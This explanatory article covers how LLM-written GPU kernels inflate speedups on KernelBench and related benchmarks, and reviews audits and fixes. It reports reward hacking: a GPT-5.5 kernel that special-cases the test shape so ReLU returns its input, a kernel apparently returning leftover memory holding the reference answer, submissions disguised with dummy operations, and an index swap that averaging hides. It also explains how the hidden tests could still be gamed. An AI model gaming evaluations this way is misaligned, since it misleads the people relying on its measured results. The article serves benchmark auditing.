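# How shortcut optimisations inflate benchmark scores for LLM-generated code

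## How a kernel benchmark turns code into a speedup figure

Most benchmarks for code-writing language models check whether a program gives the right answer. Some also time the program and score the model on how fast it runs. Much of this work concerns GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic of neural networks on graphics processors. The usual score is the speedup, which is how many times faster the model's kernel runs than an existing program for the same job. Evaluators have found that a kernel can get a high speedup without being better code, because some tasks need no computation, some tests are too narrow to catch a wrong answer, and some timers miss part of the work.

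A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that runs thousands of threads at once. A GPU kernel is a program that runs in parallel on a GPU and performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, or several in a single pass. Training or running a neural network involves launching a long series of kernels. Machine-learning researchers rarely write their own. They use PyTorch, a Python library whose operations call kernels that specialists wrote in advance.

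A custom kernel can often run faster than the library. A GPU has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory. In eager mode, PyTorch's default, each operation launches separately, so a chain of four operations writes three intermediate results to slow memory and reads them back. Combining all four into one kernel, which is called fusion, can avoid those writes and reads.

Faster kernels save money because they do the same work in less time on expensive machines. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) roughly estimates that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. Good kernels also take a long time to develop. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a kernel crucial to modern language models. It appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer architecture it serves, and adapting it to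 NVIDIA's Hopper chips took two years from their release.

That scarcity is one reason to test language models on kernel writing. Another, according to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, is that kernel writing is a bottleneck in AI development, so a model that removes it could speed up the making of further models. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* announcement stresses a practical reason, which is that a computer can grade the answers. It runs the new kernel and the old program on the same random inputs, compares their outputs and times them, and no human has to look at the code.

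### What is in KernelBench

KernelBench, from Stanford and Princeton, has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, a convolution or a loss function. Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations that a programmer could fuse. Level 3 has 50 whole networks, including the image classifier AlexNet and a small language model called MiniGPT. A fourth level has 20 more "aspirational" tasks, with no published baseline results.

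According to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, a script built each Level 2 chain by randomly picking one heavy operation and two to five lighter ones. A language model then turned the list into PyTorch code, which the researchers cleaned up and checked. Because nobody chose the operations to belong together, the operations in a chain can partly cancel each other out.

### One submission through the harness

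The harness is the benchmark code that makes inputs, runs the kernel, checks its output and times it. Each task is a short PyTorch file that contains a reference class named `Model`, whose output a submitted kernel must match. The file also contains two functions, `get_inputs`, which generates the input arrays, and `get_init_inputs`, which generates any parameters the network needs at the start. The language model returns a class named `ModelNew`, which may replace every operation in the reference or only one, and may use any programming library. Because `get_inputs` is part of the task, the model has access to the exact shape and random distribution of the test data before it writes any code.

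In one task, the reference multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. Each of the product's 65,536 entries is the sum of 131,072 smaller products, so the task involves about 8.6 billion multiplications. Ouyang and colleagues include a sample submission in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs. In it, one thread computes each entry by looping through the sum.

The harness first compiles this code. If compilation succeeds, it generates five sets of random inputs, runs `Model` and `ModelNew` on each, and compares the results. To pass, a kernel must produce outputs of the right shape on all five sets, with each number within the tolerance, the largest difference from the reference output that still counts as correct. The original harness set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.01. This was deliberately generous, to allow for lower precision and alternative algorithms,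 but it can also let wrong numbers pass.

Then comes the timing. The harness runs the kernel three times without recording anything, so that the chip's clock settles and its caches fill. It then runs the kernel 100 more times, with markers on the GPU itself to measure each run, and takes the mean. It times `Model` in the same way. Repeated runs agreed closely: the standard deviation stayed below 3% of the mean. The speedup is the ratio of the two mean times:

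$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

If the baseline takes 2 milliseconds and the kernel takes 1, the speedup is 2×. A value below 1× means the kernel is slower than the baseline. The baseline here is the reference in eager mode. Other evaluators use other programs or settings, and a slower baseline gives the same kernel a higher speedup.

Two design choices limit what this procedure can catch. First, the input shapes never change within a task. Ouyang and colleagues reasonably fixed them because they wanted specialised kernels, and kernel engineers ordinarily tune a kernel to one shape. Second, the procedure tests each kernel on only a few inputs. To justify this, the researchers took 100 generated kernels and compared testing on five random inputs with testing on 100. Fifty kernels passed every time, 19 gave wrong values every time, and the other 31 failed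 to compile, crashed or returned an array of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. This is fair evidence that five draws from a generator do about as well as 100 draws from the same generator, but it doesn't cover inputs that the generator never produces.

*CliffCompaction* (2026), a paper on coding agents, still uses this procedure for its CUDA kernels, including the five random inputs and the tolerance of 0.01, but with ten warm-up runs and ten timed runs.

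### From single kernels to a benchmark score

A benchmark needs one number for many tasks, and a model can be good in different ways: a few very fast kernels, or a lot of correct but slow ones. KernelBench's answer is fast_p, the share of all tasks on which the kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the baseline. For *N* tasks,

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

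where the term in the sum is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model attempts four tasks, fails one, and reaches speedups of 0.5×, 1.2× and 3× on the rest. Its fast_0 is 75%, which is simply its rate of correct answers. Its fast_1 is 50% and its fast_2 is 25%. Many evaluators report an average speedup as well, most often the geometric mean, which for these three correct kernels is the cube root of 0.5 × 1.2 × 3, or about 1.22×. Other averages of the same kernels give other figures.

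The first results were poor. With one attempt per task on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, the share of kernels that were correct and faster than eager PyTorch looked like this for three of the models in the 2025 paper:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% |

DeepSeek R1's Level 2 figure rose to 72% when it could revise its code over ten turns with feedback from compiler errors and timing profiles. Some of the gains, such as a 2.9× speedup on GELU (a function that networks apply to each number separately), came from textbook fusion.

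These figures are now out of date. *LLM4LLM* (2026) collects Level 2 results for later systems, and three of the systems measured on A100 GPUs got every task correct and beat the baseline on at least 98% of tasks. Newer benchmarks set harder standards. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), from NVIDIA, scores kernels against the limits of the hardware as well as against PyTorch code. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that kernels from Amazon's automated search run a geometric mean of 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline on 209 *SOL-ExecBench* problems. Models can clearly write fast kernels, but it is harder to tell how much of any particular speedup figure comes from that ability.

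### Three ways to earn the same figure

The harness records a few output arrays and a duration, but not how the kernel arrived at the numbers. A high speedup can have at least three different causes.

The code may compute the same function on every valid input with less computation. One Level 1 task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal. A generated kernel that skips the zeros and scales each row by a single number ran 13 times as fast as eager PyTorch.

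The code may match the reference only on the test inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The kernel simply returns its input, and it passes because the task's test inputs contain no negative numbers.

The code may also skip the computation. METR threw out one implausibly fast result because, as far as its staff could tell, the kernel had allocated a block of memory that still held the reference implementation's answer and returned the contents.

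These kernels need different remedies. Negative test inputs expose the ReLU kernel. The diagonal kernel is correct on every input, so no test input will expose it, and most programmers would call it a good optimisation. If its 13× speedup seems too high, the problem is the reference, which builds a large matrix of zeros that a careful programmer would have avoided. Fresh inputs may not catch the kernel that returns leftover memory, because the reference computes the right answer for those inputs too and may leave it in the same place. Fixing that requires a change in how the harness handles memory.

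A shortcut is a change that raises the score by leaving out work the task was meant to require. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a measured score in any way that defeats the purpose of measuring it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds from a single training project. In one, the submission just calls the PyTorch operation it was supposed to replace. In another, it adds zeros to an array and multiplies by ones so that it appears to contain a custom kernel. Reward hacking does not have to be intentional, since a false assumption inflates the speedup by the same amount whether the model builds it in by mistake or on purpose.

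### The main audits

Several groups have examined how much of KernelBench's scores would remain under a stricter procedure. One of them, METR, dropped 45 of the 250 tasks in February 2025, mostly because their outputs were too close to zero, too uniform or too insensitive to the input, and added 14 tasks from newer AI systems. Its agents then attempted each task up to 300 times on an H100 GPU.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's post *KernelBench v0.1* describes an official revision of the benchmark released later that year. The revision enlarged many of the inputs, repaired or replaced faulty tasks, and added an optional generator that draws test data from several distributions. The *KernelBench* implementation in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of model tests, follows this revised version.

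*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes robust-kbench, a replacement harness built by the Japanese company Sakana AI. The researchers ran an evolutionary search on the 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2, with language models repeatedly proposing variants of earlier correct kernels. They compared the speedups with and without the tasks they judged faulty. Robust-kbench checks each kernel on several input shapes, starting parameters and random seeds. It also covers the backward pass, which computes the gradients needed for training.

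Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford published KernelBench-Verified in July 2026, after testing seven models in May. The models wrote each kernel in one turn, without feedback, and the fastest correct kernel out of five samples counted for each task. The researchers made two main changes to the benchmark procedure. First, the PyTorch baseline uses TF32, a reduced-precision mode that speeds up 32-bit matrix multiplication on recent NVIDIA chips. Second, a hidden test repeats the correctness check with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The model did not see the hidden test's inputs when it wrote the code.

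The harnesses differ in their settings too:

| Benchmark | Evaluators | GPU | Inputs for the correctness check | Tolerance | Warm-up runs | Timed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Ouyang and colleagues | L40S | five random sets, one shape | 0.01 | 3 | 100 |
| robust-kbench | Lange and colleagues | H100 | several shapes, starting parameters and seeds | 0.00001 | 25 | 2,000 |
| KernelBench-Verified | Zhang and colleagues | H200 | standard inputs and three rescaled versions, one shape | 0.001 | 3 | 10 |

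Whether a kernel counts as correct therefore depends on the benchmark. A kernel that returns 1.005 where the reference returns 1 passes in the original KernelBench and fails in the other two.

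## Tasks whose answer reduces to a constant or a cheaper formula

In a few KernelBench tasks, the operations cancel out and the output is the same constant for every input, so a kernel can skip all the computation and still return the right answer. In other tasks, the output depends on the input, but a simpler formula gives the same result as the reference implementation with less computation. Several of the highest published speedups come from these two kinds of task.

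Most of the degenerate tasks are among the randomly assembled chains of Level 2. One takes the largest number in each row and then averages the single number left, which a programmer building a network by hand would have little reason to do.

### Three tasks that always return zero

Zhang and colleagues found three Level 2 tasks, numbers 23, 80 and 83, whose reference returns zero for every input.

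Task 23 runs a convolution, then group normalisation, and then takes the mean of the result. Group normalisation splits the channels of an array into groups and rescales each group so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1. If a group holds the values $x_1, \dots, x_m$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, each value becomes

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

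where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since the original values add up to $m\mu$, the new ones add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i = \frac{m\mu - m\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} = 0$$

Every group sums to zero, so the mean over all the groups is zero as well.

PyTorch's group normalisation also multiplies each channel by a trainable scale, initially 1, and adds a trainable shift, initially 0. In general, the output of task 23 is zero only while the scales and shifts keep these starting values, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as zero whatever the weights. The benchmark uses a freshly built network, so the output is zero there, but a kernel that returned zeros would usually be wrong in a trained network.

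Task 80 multiplies the input by a weight matrix, takes the largest value in each row, subtracts the row's mean and applies GELU. Taking the maximum leaves one number $m$ in each row. The mean of one number is itself, so the subtraction gives $m - m = 0$, and GELU(0) is 0.

Task 83 runs a convolution and group normalisation, replaces each value $x$ with $\min(x, 0)$, and then clamps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The minimum leaves no value above 0, and the clamp raises every negative value to 0, so the result is all zeros. The last step, dropout, sets some values to zero at random and rescales the others, which changes nothing in an array of zeros.

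GPT-5.5 recognised all three identities and returned zeros directly. Dividing the baseline's time by the speedup gives the time each of its kernels took:

| Task | Baseline time | GPT-5.5's speedup | Implied kernel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1.54 ms | 71× | 0.022 ms |
| 80 | 0.386 ms | 34× | 0.011 ms |
| 83 | 4.27 ms | 235× | 0.018 ms |

The kernel for task 83 got about seven times the speedup of the kernel for task 80, even though it took longer to run. All three kernels do almost no work, so their speedups mostly reflect how much unnecessary work the reference does. Zhang and colleagues dropped the three tasks, partly because such large speedups would dominate the Level 2 average.

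Other models find the same identities. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 as kernel-writing agents and reported that models frequently exploited task 80.

### Constants from softmax

Softmax is another common source of constant outputs. It turns $n$ numbers into $n$ positive numbers that add up to 1:

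$$\text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{x_j}}$$

Softmax outputs always add up to 1, so the mean of all $n$ outputs is always $1/n$. METR gives mean(softmax(x)) as an example of the tasks it removed. A softmax over an axis of length one always returns 1, because the formula becomes $e^x / e^x$.

Level 2 task 13 contains a softmax of this kind. The task runs a three-dimensional transposed convolution, averages over the channels, adds a bias, and applies softmax across the one remaining channel, which always gives 1. It then applies tanh and multiplies by a fixed scaling factor, so every output is tanh(1), about 0.762, times that factor.

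Lange and colleagues show a kernel from their own search that uses this fact and runs 123.6 times as fast as eager PyTorch. The code includes a comment that the softmax of a single value is always 1.0, and the next lines write tanh(1.0) times the scaling factor into the output. The code above that comment contains a full set of nested loops for the convolution, but their result never reaches the output, so the compiler can delete them. A reader who skimmed the source could easily mistake it for a real convolution kernel.

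### Why more test inputs do not help

The right answer to tasks 80 and 83 is zero for every input. A stricter correctness check that tests more inputs or new array shapes therefore can't expose a kernel that returns zeros.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to speed up KernelBench tasks. They considered five random inputs too few and checked each program on 1,000. Their highest speedup on an A100 GPU was still about 120×. *CudaForge* (2025), a paper on a different kernel-writing system, identifies the task behind that figure as number 83. CUDA-L1's winning solution contains no CUDA kernel. A comment in its code refers to calculating the convolution's output shape, which is the only information needed to return an array of zeros.

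Task 23 is a partial exception. If a test gave random values to the trainable scales, the task's output would depend on the input, and a kernel that returned zeros would fail. For the other two tasks, an evaluator has to examine the reference itself.

### Correct algebra on a wasteful reference

A cheaper formula can also give a large speedup on a task whose output does vary. The diagonal matrix multiplication, Level 1 task 12, is one example. The reference expands the diagonal entries $a_1, \dots, a_N$ into a full $N \times N$ matrix $D$ and multiplies it by an ordinary matrix $B$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns. But $D_{ik}$ is zero unless $k = i$, so each entry of the result is

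$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} D_{ik} B_{kj} = a_i B_{ij}$$

The reference does $N^2M$ multiplications where $NM$ are enough. The rewrite achieved a speedup of 13× in the original KernelBench paper, 51× on an H100 for Lange and colleagues, and 64× on an A100 for Li and colleagues. The matrices have thousands of rows, so the rewrite reduces the arithmetic by a far larger factor than any of these. The speedups are smaller because even the short formula spends time reading $B$ from memory and writing $C$ back.

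Tasks 14 and 15 multiply triangular matrices, which have only zeros on one side of the diagonal. If $A$ and $B$ are both lower triangular, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ needs only the terms from $k = j$ to $k = i$:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=j}^{i} A_{ik} B_{kj} \quad \text{for } i \ge j$$

The product of two lower triangular matrices is zero above the diagonal. The remaining entries need only $N(N+1)(N+2)/6$ multiplications, compared with $N^3$ for a general matrix multiplication. For large matrices, about five sixths of the general method's multiplications have a zero factor. The task specifies triangular matrices, so a kernel can skip these multiplications even though it would give wrong answers for other matrices. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this in their hidden test, where the rescaled inputs keep every zero in place, so a kernel that relies on the triangular shape still passes.

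Some of the random chains in Level 2 also have much shorter equivalents. Task 18 multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix and adds a bias, then sums the outputs. After that it applies a maximum, an average and log-sum-exp steps. The sum leaves a single number $s$. The maximum and the average of a single number are the number itself, and $\log(e^s) = s$, so everything after the sum has no effect. The sum has a shortcut as well. If $w_j$ is the vector of weights for output $j$ and $b_j$ is its bias, then

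$$\sum_j (w_j \cdot x + b_j) = \Big(\sum_j w_j\Big) \cdot x + \sum_j b_j$$

A kernel can sum the weight vectors first and then compute one dot product per input, whereas the reference computes one for every output.

Tasks 42 and 44 average the output of a transposed convolution, an operation that multiplies each input value by every weight in a small filter and adds the products into a larger array. Apart from the bias and any values trimmed at the edges, the sum of the output is therefore the sum of each input channel times the sum of its filter weights, added across channels. A kernel can compute the average from these sums without producing the larger array.

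The best models in KernelBench-Verified got speedups of more than 10× on each of these three Level 2 tasks. Zhang and colleagues kept the tasks because their outputs still depend on the input, so a kernel has to do some computation.

### Do these rewrites show skill?

Researchers disagree about how much credit a model deserves for these shortcuts. Li and colleagues present the diagonal rewrite as a showcase for their training method. They argue that their system discovered optimisation techniques from speedup scores alone, without human expertise. Their view has some merit, because a good engineer looks for unnecessary work before tuning anything, and the rewrite would speed up any program that contains the same wasteful multiplication.

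*CudaForge* examined the ten CUDA-L1 solutions with the highest speedups and found that nine contained no custom CUDA kernel and relied on PyTorch's own operations. The top two were task 83 and the diagonal multiplication. These solutions show that a model can simplify a PyTorch program, but they are weak evidence that it can program a GPU.

Zhang and colleagues take a middle position. They used two language models to look for reward hacking in the fast kernels that had passed their other checks, and told both to accept algebraic simplification as long as the output is mathematically equivalent. By that standard, returning zeros on task 80 is legitimate, so they blame the benchmark's specification rather than the kernel. They still exclude the task because they think the speedup shows only that the model that wrote the kernel analysed the specification well.

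*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* also concedes that returning zeros is arguably a valid optimisation, though not the intended one. Its 59-task test set excludes tasks 80 and 24 because both allowed unintended shortcuts. A language model that reviewed the remaining attempts still flagged between 104 and 139 GPT-5.2 attempts in each version of the agent for returning a constant or stored output. It rarely flagged weaker models for this, which the paper attributes to the sophisticated reasoning needed to find a stored answer that passes the check.

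Both sides have a point, because they are judging different abilities. Spotting that a chain of operations cancels out takes reasoning, but a GPU kernel benchmark counts it as skill at GPU programming. The size of the speedup is also misleading, since it depends on how wasteful the reference implementation is. Speeding up the degenerate tasks has no practical use either, because nobody needs a network that always returns zero.

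Keeping a task whenever its output depends on the input is a clear rule, but it treats some very similar cases differently. The rewrite of task 18 counts towards the score although it removes almost all of a matrix multiplication, while the rewrite of task 80 is excluded because it removes all of one. One fix would be to write the short formula into the reference, so that a kernel gets credit only for running faster than a program that already uses that formula.

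### Filtering out faulty tasks

METR filtered tasks by the outputs of their reference implementations. It removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors can obscure the real values. It also removed tasks whose outputs barely changed between random seeds, because a kernel could store one answer and return it every time. Tasks with nearly uniform outputs were removed because they are unrealistically easy to optimise. METR reports removing 45 tasks, while the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives 43 without explaining the difference, so METR's own count is probably more reliable.

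The filters also caught tasks whose output is constant only for the test inputs. One type applies an activation function over a range where its output doesn't vary. METR's example is relu(x − 2), which is zero whenever x is below 2. If the test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the output is always zero, although an input of 3 would give 1.

Another type of task averages over a very large array. The mean of $n$ independent random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For a million numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is about 0.29, so the mean is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of only about 0.0003. A kernel that always returned 0.5 would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01. Loss functions, which average an error over many values, have the same weakness. METR repaired some of these tasks by giving the inputs a random variance,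 so that the right answer changed from test to test, and others by varying the network's weights.

METR warned that some of the tasks it kept were probably still flawed, and said that better weights or test inputs could have fixed many of those it removed.

Zhang and colleagues' detector checks only for true constants. They ran all 250 references with three random seeds on each of four kinds of input: the standard inputs and the three rescaled versions from their hidden test. A task counted as degenerate only if its output stayed the same across the seeds for all four kinds.

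Testing several kinds of input was important because the standard inputs alone made some tasks look constant when they were not. Most of these false alarms came from the deep networks in Level 3, which are untrained and can produce outputs so small that rounding error hides the differences between them. For each false alarm, the output changed under at least one of the rescaled inputs. Only tasks 23, 80 and 83 had constant outputs for every kind of input.

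This test can't find a formula that needs less computation, like the one for task 18. It also doesn't measure how much an output varies. Task 44 passes, but its output changed by less than 0.01 between random inputs when Lange and colleagues tested the original version of the benchmark. With the original tolerance of 0.01, a stored answer might well have been enough.

### Repairing tasks in KernelBench v0.1

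The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired tasks where possible and replaced only those that were "fundamentally unfixable". In Level 1, the researchers corrected loss functions that summed errors instead of averaging them, and removed multiplications that pushed outputs close to zero. They replaced two tasks, a product over an axis and a cosine-similarity loss.

Level 2 needed more work because many of its chains of operations partly cancelled out. Some applied a softmax after a global mean, which always gave 1. Others enlarged an array with a transposed convolution and then shrank it by pooling, or normalised an array a second time, which had no effect. The researchers reordered the operations and restored missing layers. In Level 3, they changed the recurrent networks, which had kept hidden state between calls, to take that state as an input and return it as an output.

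The lab deliberately kept some tasks that METR had flagged, where drastic reductions or redundant operations reflected ordinary practice or exposed interesting edge cases. Its example is classification, where a network normally reduces a large array to a few scores. This is reasonable because a benchmark without large reductions would leave out a common part of real networks. But it also means that some tasks can still be rewritten to need less computation.

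The v0.1 revision was meant to make every Level 2 output vary with its input, but it seems to have missed tasks 23, 80 and 83, which always return zero. These tasks were still constant in the version Zhang and colleagues used, which was apparently the enlarged v0.1. The ReLU task in KernelBench-Verified has about 1.6 billion input values, far too many to process in the 0.013 milliseconds that the original ReLU task took.

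### What the fall from 3.13× to 1.49× measures

Lange and colleagues removed far more tasks than anyone else. Their search averaged a 3.13× speedup on all 200 tasks it covered, but only 1.49× after they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. They concluded that the higher figure came largely from loopholes in the benchmark.

Their list of excluded tasks suggests a more complicated explanation. They applied four numerical tests modelled on METR's, which covered the range of the outputs, their variation across seeds, their uniformity along axes and their response to new inputs. They also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, pick out tasks whose baseline was inefficient or did redundant work. A count of the 88 excluded tasks gives this breakdown:

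| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed at least one numerical test | 9 | 17 |
| Flagged only as inefficient | 10 | 52 |
| Kept | 81 | 31 |

62 of the 88 exclusions rest entirely on the language model's judgement. Some of these references are wasteful, including those for the diagonal and triangular multiplications, but many others look ordinary. Task 76 in Level 2 multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies ReLU. This is one of the most common layers in a neural network. Eager PyTorch is slower on it than a good fused kernel would be, but Level 2 exists to test fusion.

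Level 1 task 88, an even clearer case, is a version of GELU that eager PyTorch computes with seven separate kernels. Lange and colleagues excluded it as inefficient, while Zhang and colleagues use it as their example of a genuine optimisation. GPT-5.5 fused the seven steps into one kernel that ran 8.5 times as fast and passed every hidden test. Lange and colleagues also excluded KernelBench's RMSNorm task, although the kernels they highlight from their own benchmark include one for RMSNorm.

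The numerical tests also passed at least one task that they should have excluded. According to the list, task 83 passed all four tests, and only the language model's flag excluded it. Its output is always zero, so it should have failed at least the range test.

The exclusions also changed the mix of tasks, reducing Level 2 from 100 of the original 200 to 31 of the remaining 112. Most of the remaining tasks are single operations, which offer less to fuse than Level 2's chains, so the average would probably have fallen even if no kernel had exploited anything.

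Extreme cases clearly account for some of the fall. If 3.13× is an arithmetic mean over all 200 tasks, removing just the 123.6× softmax kernel and the 51× diagonal kernel would lower it to about 2.28×. Those two would account for about half of the fall, although the diagonal kernel uses correct algebra to compute a useful result. The other half would come from 86 tasks that involve a mix of degenerate outputs, formulas that need less computation, and ordinary fusion, whose separate contributions can't be worked out from the two averages.

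## Shortcuts that are right only for the test inputs

Some kernels pass because the test inputs share a property that other valid inputs lack, such as being positive. These kernels can give wrong answers on inputs without that property, unlike a kernel that returns zeros on a degenerate task, which is right for every input. Better test inputs can therefore expose them, although it isn't always obvious what to change.

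### A ReLU kernel that returns its input

Level 1 task 19 applies ReLU to a 4,096 × 393,216 array whose values `get_inputs` draws uniformly between 0 and 1. ReLU changes only negative numbers, so the correct output is the same as the input.

GPT-5.5's kernel for this task returns its input unchanged if the dimensions are 4,096 and 393,216. For any other shape, it runs an ordinary ReLU kernel that handles negative numbers correctly. Zhang and colleagues measured a 374× speedup, the highest in their evaluation. They consider the shortcut deliberate, and the code supports this view, because a programmer who thought that returning the input was always correct would have had no reason to include a real ReLU kernel.

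A test can catch this kernel only by keeping the original shape and changing the values, because every other shape leads to the correct branch. Zhang and colleagues did this by negating the inputs, which made every correct output zero. The kernel instead returned the negative numbers unchanged, with errors of up to 1.

This weakness may have entered KernelBench after its first release. Sakana AI's online collection of generated kernels, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, includes an earlier version of the benchmark's sigmoid task. Its inputs were normally distributed, so about half were negative. If the ReLU task originally used the same distribution, a kernel that simply returned its input would have failed. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab writes that v0.1 tasks still use normally distributed inputs by default, but the ReLU task that Zhang and colleagues reproduce does not.

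### Four versions of every input

The hidden test in KernelBench-Verified runs each kernel on four versions of the task's inputs, all with the original shape:

| Version | Change to the inputs | What it is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | ordinary mistakes |
| Scaled up | × 3 | overflow in exponentials, and rounding errors that build up in long sums |
| Scaled down | × 0.01 | underflow near zero, and division by a very small variance |
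| Negated | × −1 | code that works only for positive numbers |

Zhang and colleagues count a kernel as incorrect if it fails on any version, and they leave its speedup out of the average. They time kernels only on the original inputs, which keeps their timings comparable with the public benchmark's. Before testing any kernels, they ran the references on all four versions and discarded 2 of the 1,000 combinations of task and version because the reference produced an error, an infinity or a NaN. A NaN ("not a number") is the result of an undefined operation such as zero times infinity.

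Negation exposed the most failures for every model. Only about 30% of those failures also showed up under one of the two rescaled versions, so the versions mostly expose different faults.

The test can still miss a shortcut when a task's original inputs are all positive, because none of the four versions then mixes positive and negative numbers. A ReLU kernel could check a single number, return the whole input if it is positive or zeros if it is negative, and pass all four. The optional generator in KernelBench v0.1, `rand_mix`, could catch that kernel because it can produce both positive and negative numbers, by drawing from a normal distribution or uniformly between −1 and 1. But its pool also includes exponential and log-normal distributions, which produce only positive numbers, so an evaluator who used just one randomly chosen distribution might miss the fault.

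Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate four fixed transformations. They also warn against telling a model which versions it failed, since it could adjust its code to those versions without fixing the underlying fault.

### A variance formula that fails on rescaled inputs

The hidden test also catches honest numerical mistakes. In Level 2 task 37, GPT-5.5 fused the activation function Swish, a bias and group normalisation into one kernel. Group normalisation needs the variance of each group, which a kernel can calculate in two ways:

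$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i - \mu)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}x_i^2 - \mu^2$$

The middle expression needs the mean $\mu$ first, so a simple program reads the data twice. The expression on the right needs only one pass, because the kernel can sum the numbers and their squares at the same time. GPT-5.5 used the one-pass formula.

The two are equal in exact arithmetic, but a 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits. Suppose a group has a mean of 1,000 and a variance of 0.01. The one-pass formula then subtracts 1,000,000 from 1,000,000.01. Near a million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the larger term rounds to 1,000,000 and the calculated variance is zero.

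On the original inputs, the kernel's error was below 0.0001. It rose to 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large and to 0.089 when they were a hundredth of the size. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first increase to cancellation and the second to rounding errors magnified by a tiny variance. Tripling every number in a group can't by itself explain the first increase, because it multiplies both terms of the formula by nine. But this kernel applies Swish and adds a fixed bias before it normalises, so rescaling the task's inputs also changes how large the mean is compared with the spread.

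A kernel can avoid a second pass without losing accuracy by using Welford's algorithm, which updates a running mean and a running sum of squared deviations as each number arrives and avoids the dangerous subtraction. But Zhang and colleagues found that leading models consistently write the unstable version. That version also appears in a GPT-5.5 kernel for task 94, which the researchers present as a successful optimisation.

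### How many tasks the hidden test affected

Zhang and colleagues counted a task as affected by the hidden test if any of their seven models wrote a kernel that passed on the original inputs but failed on another version. They counted it as affected by the TF32 baseline if any model's speedup fell by half or more when they switched baselines.

| | Hidden test only | Both corrections | Tasks in the level |
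|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 26 | 0 | 100 |
| Level 2 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Level 3 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| All levels | 29 (11.6%) | 6 (2.4%) | 250 |

The hidden test therefore changed at least one verdict on 35 tasks, or 14% of the benchmark. This is not a rate of cheating, because a task counts if even one of the seven models failed, and the total includes numerical mistakes like the variance formula as well as deliberate shortcuts.

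Most of the affected tasks are single operations, where a shortcut can replace the entire computation. The hidden test lowered GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup over the original baseline on Level 1 from 1.37× to 1.17×. The ReLU kernel could account for a good part of that drop, because one 374× result raises a geometric mean over 100 tasks by about 6% compared with a kernel that only matches the baseline. GPT-5.5 still solved 99% of Level 1 tasks. With five samples per task, a slower correct kernel can replace a fast one that fails.

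### Shortcuts that passed the hidden test

After both corrections, 453 kernels still beat the baseline. Zhang and colleagues checked the ones that both language-model reviewers had flagged and judged four to be reward hacks.

One of the four, written by Kimi K2.6, calculates a hinge loss, which measures how far a set of predictions is from targets of +1 or −1. The task has a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix of predictions $p_{ij}$ and a single list of 32,768 targets. The reference matches the targets to the columns:

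$$L = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max(0,\ 1 - p_{ij}t_j)$$

The kernel uses $t_i$ instead of $t_j$, so it matches the targets to the rows. Most of the individual terms it changes are wrong, but the average hides this. The original predictions lie between 0 and 1, so no term is negative and the maximum has no effect. The kernel's error is then

$$L_{\text{kernel}} - L = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_{ij}(t_j - t_i)$$

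If the predictions were all equal, this would be exactly zero, because the matrix is square and each target appears equally often either way. Random variation in the predictions leaves a typical error of about 0.00001, a hundredth of the tolerance. Negating the inputs doesn't help, because it flips the signs of both the predictions and the targets, so every product stays the same.

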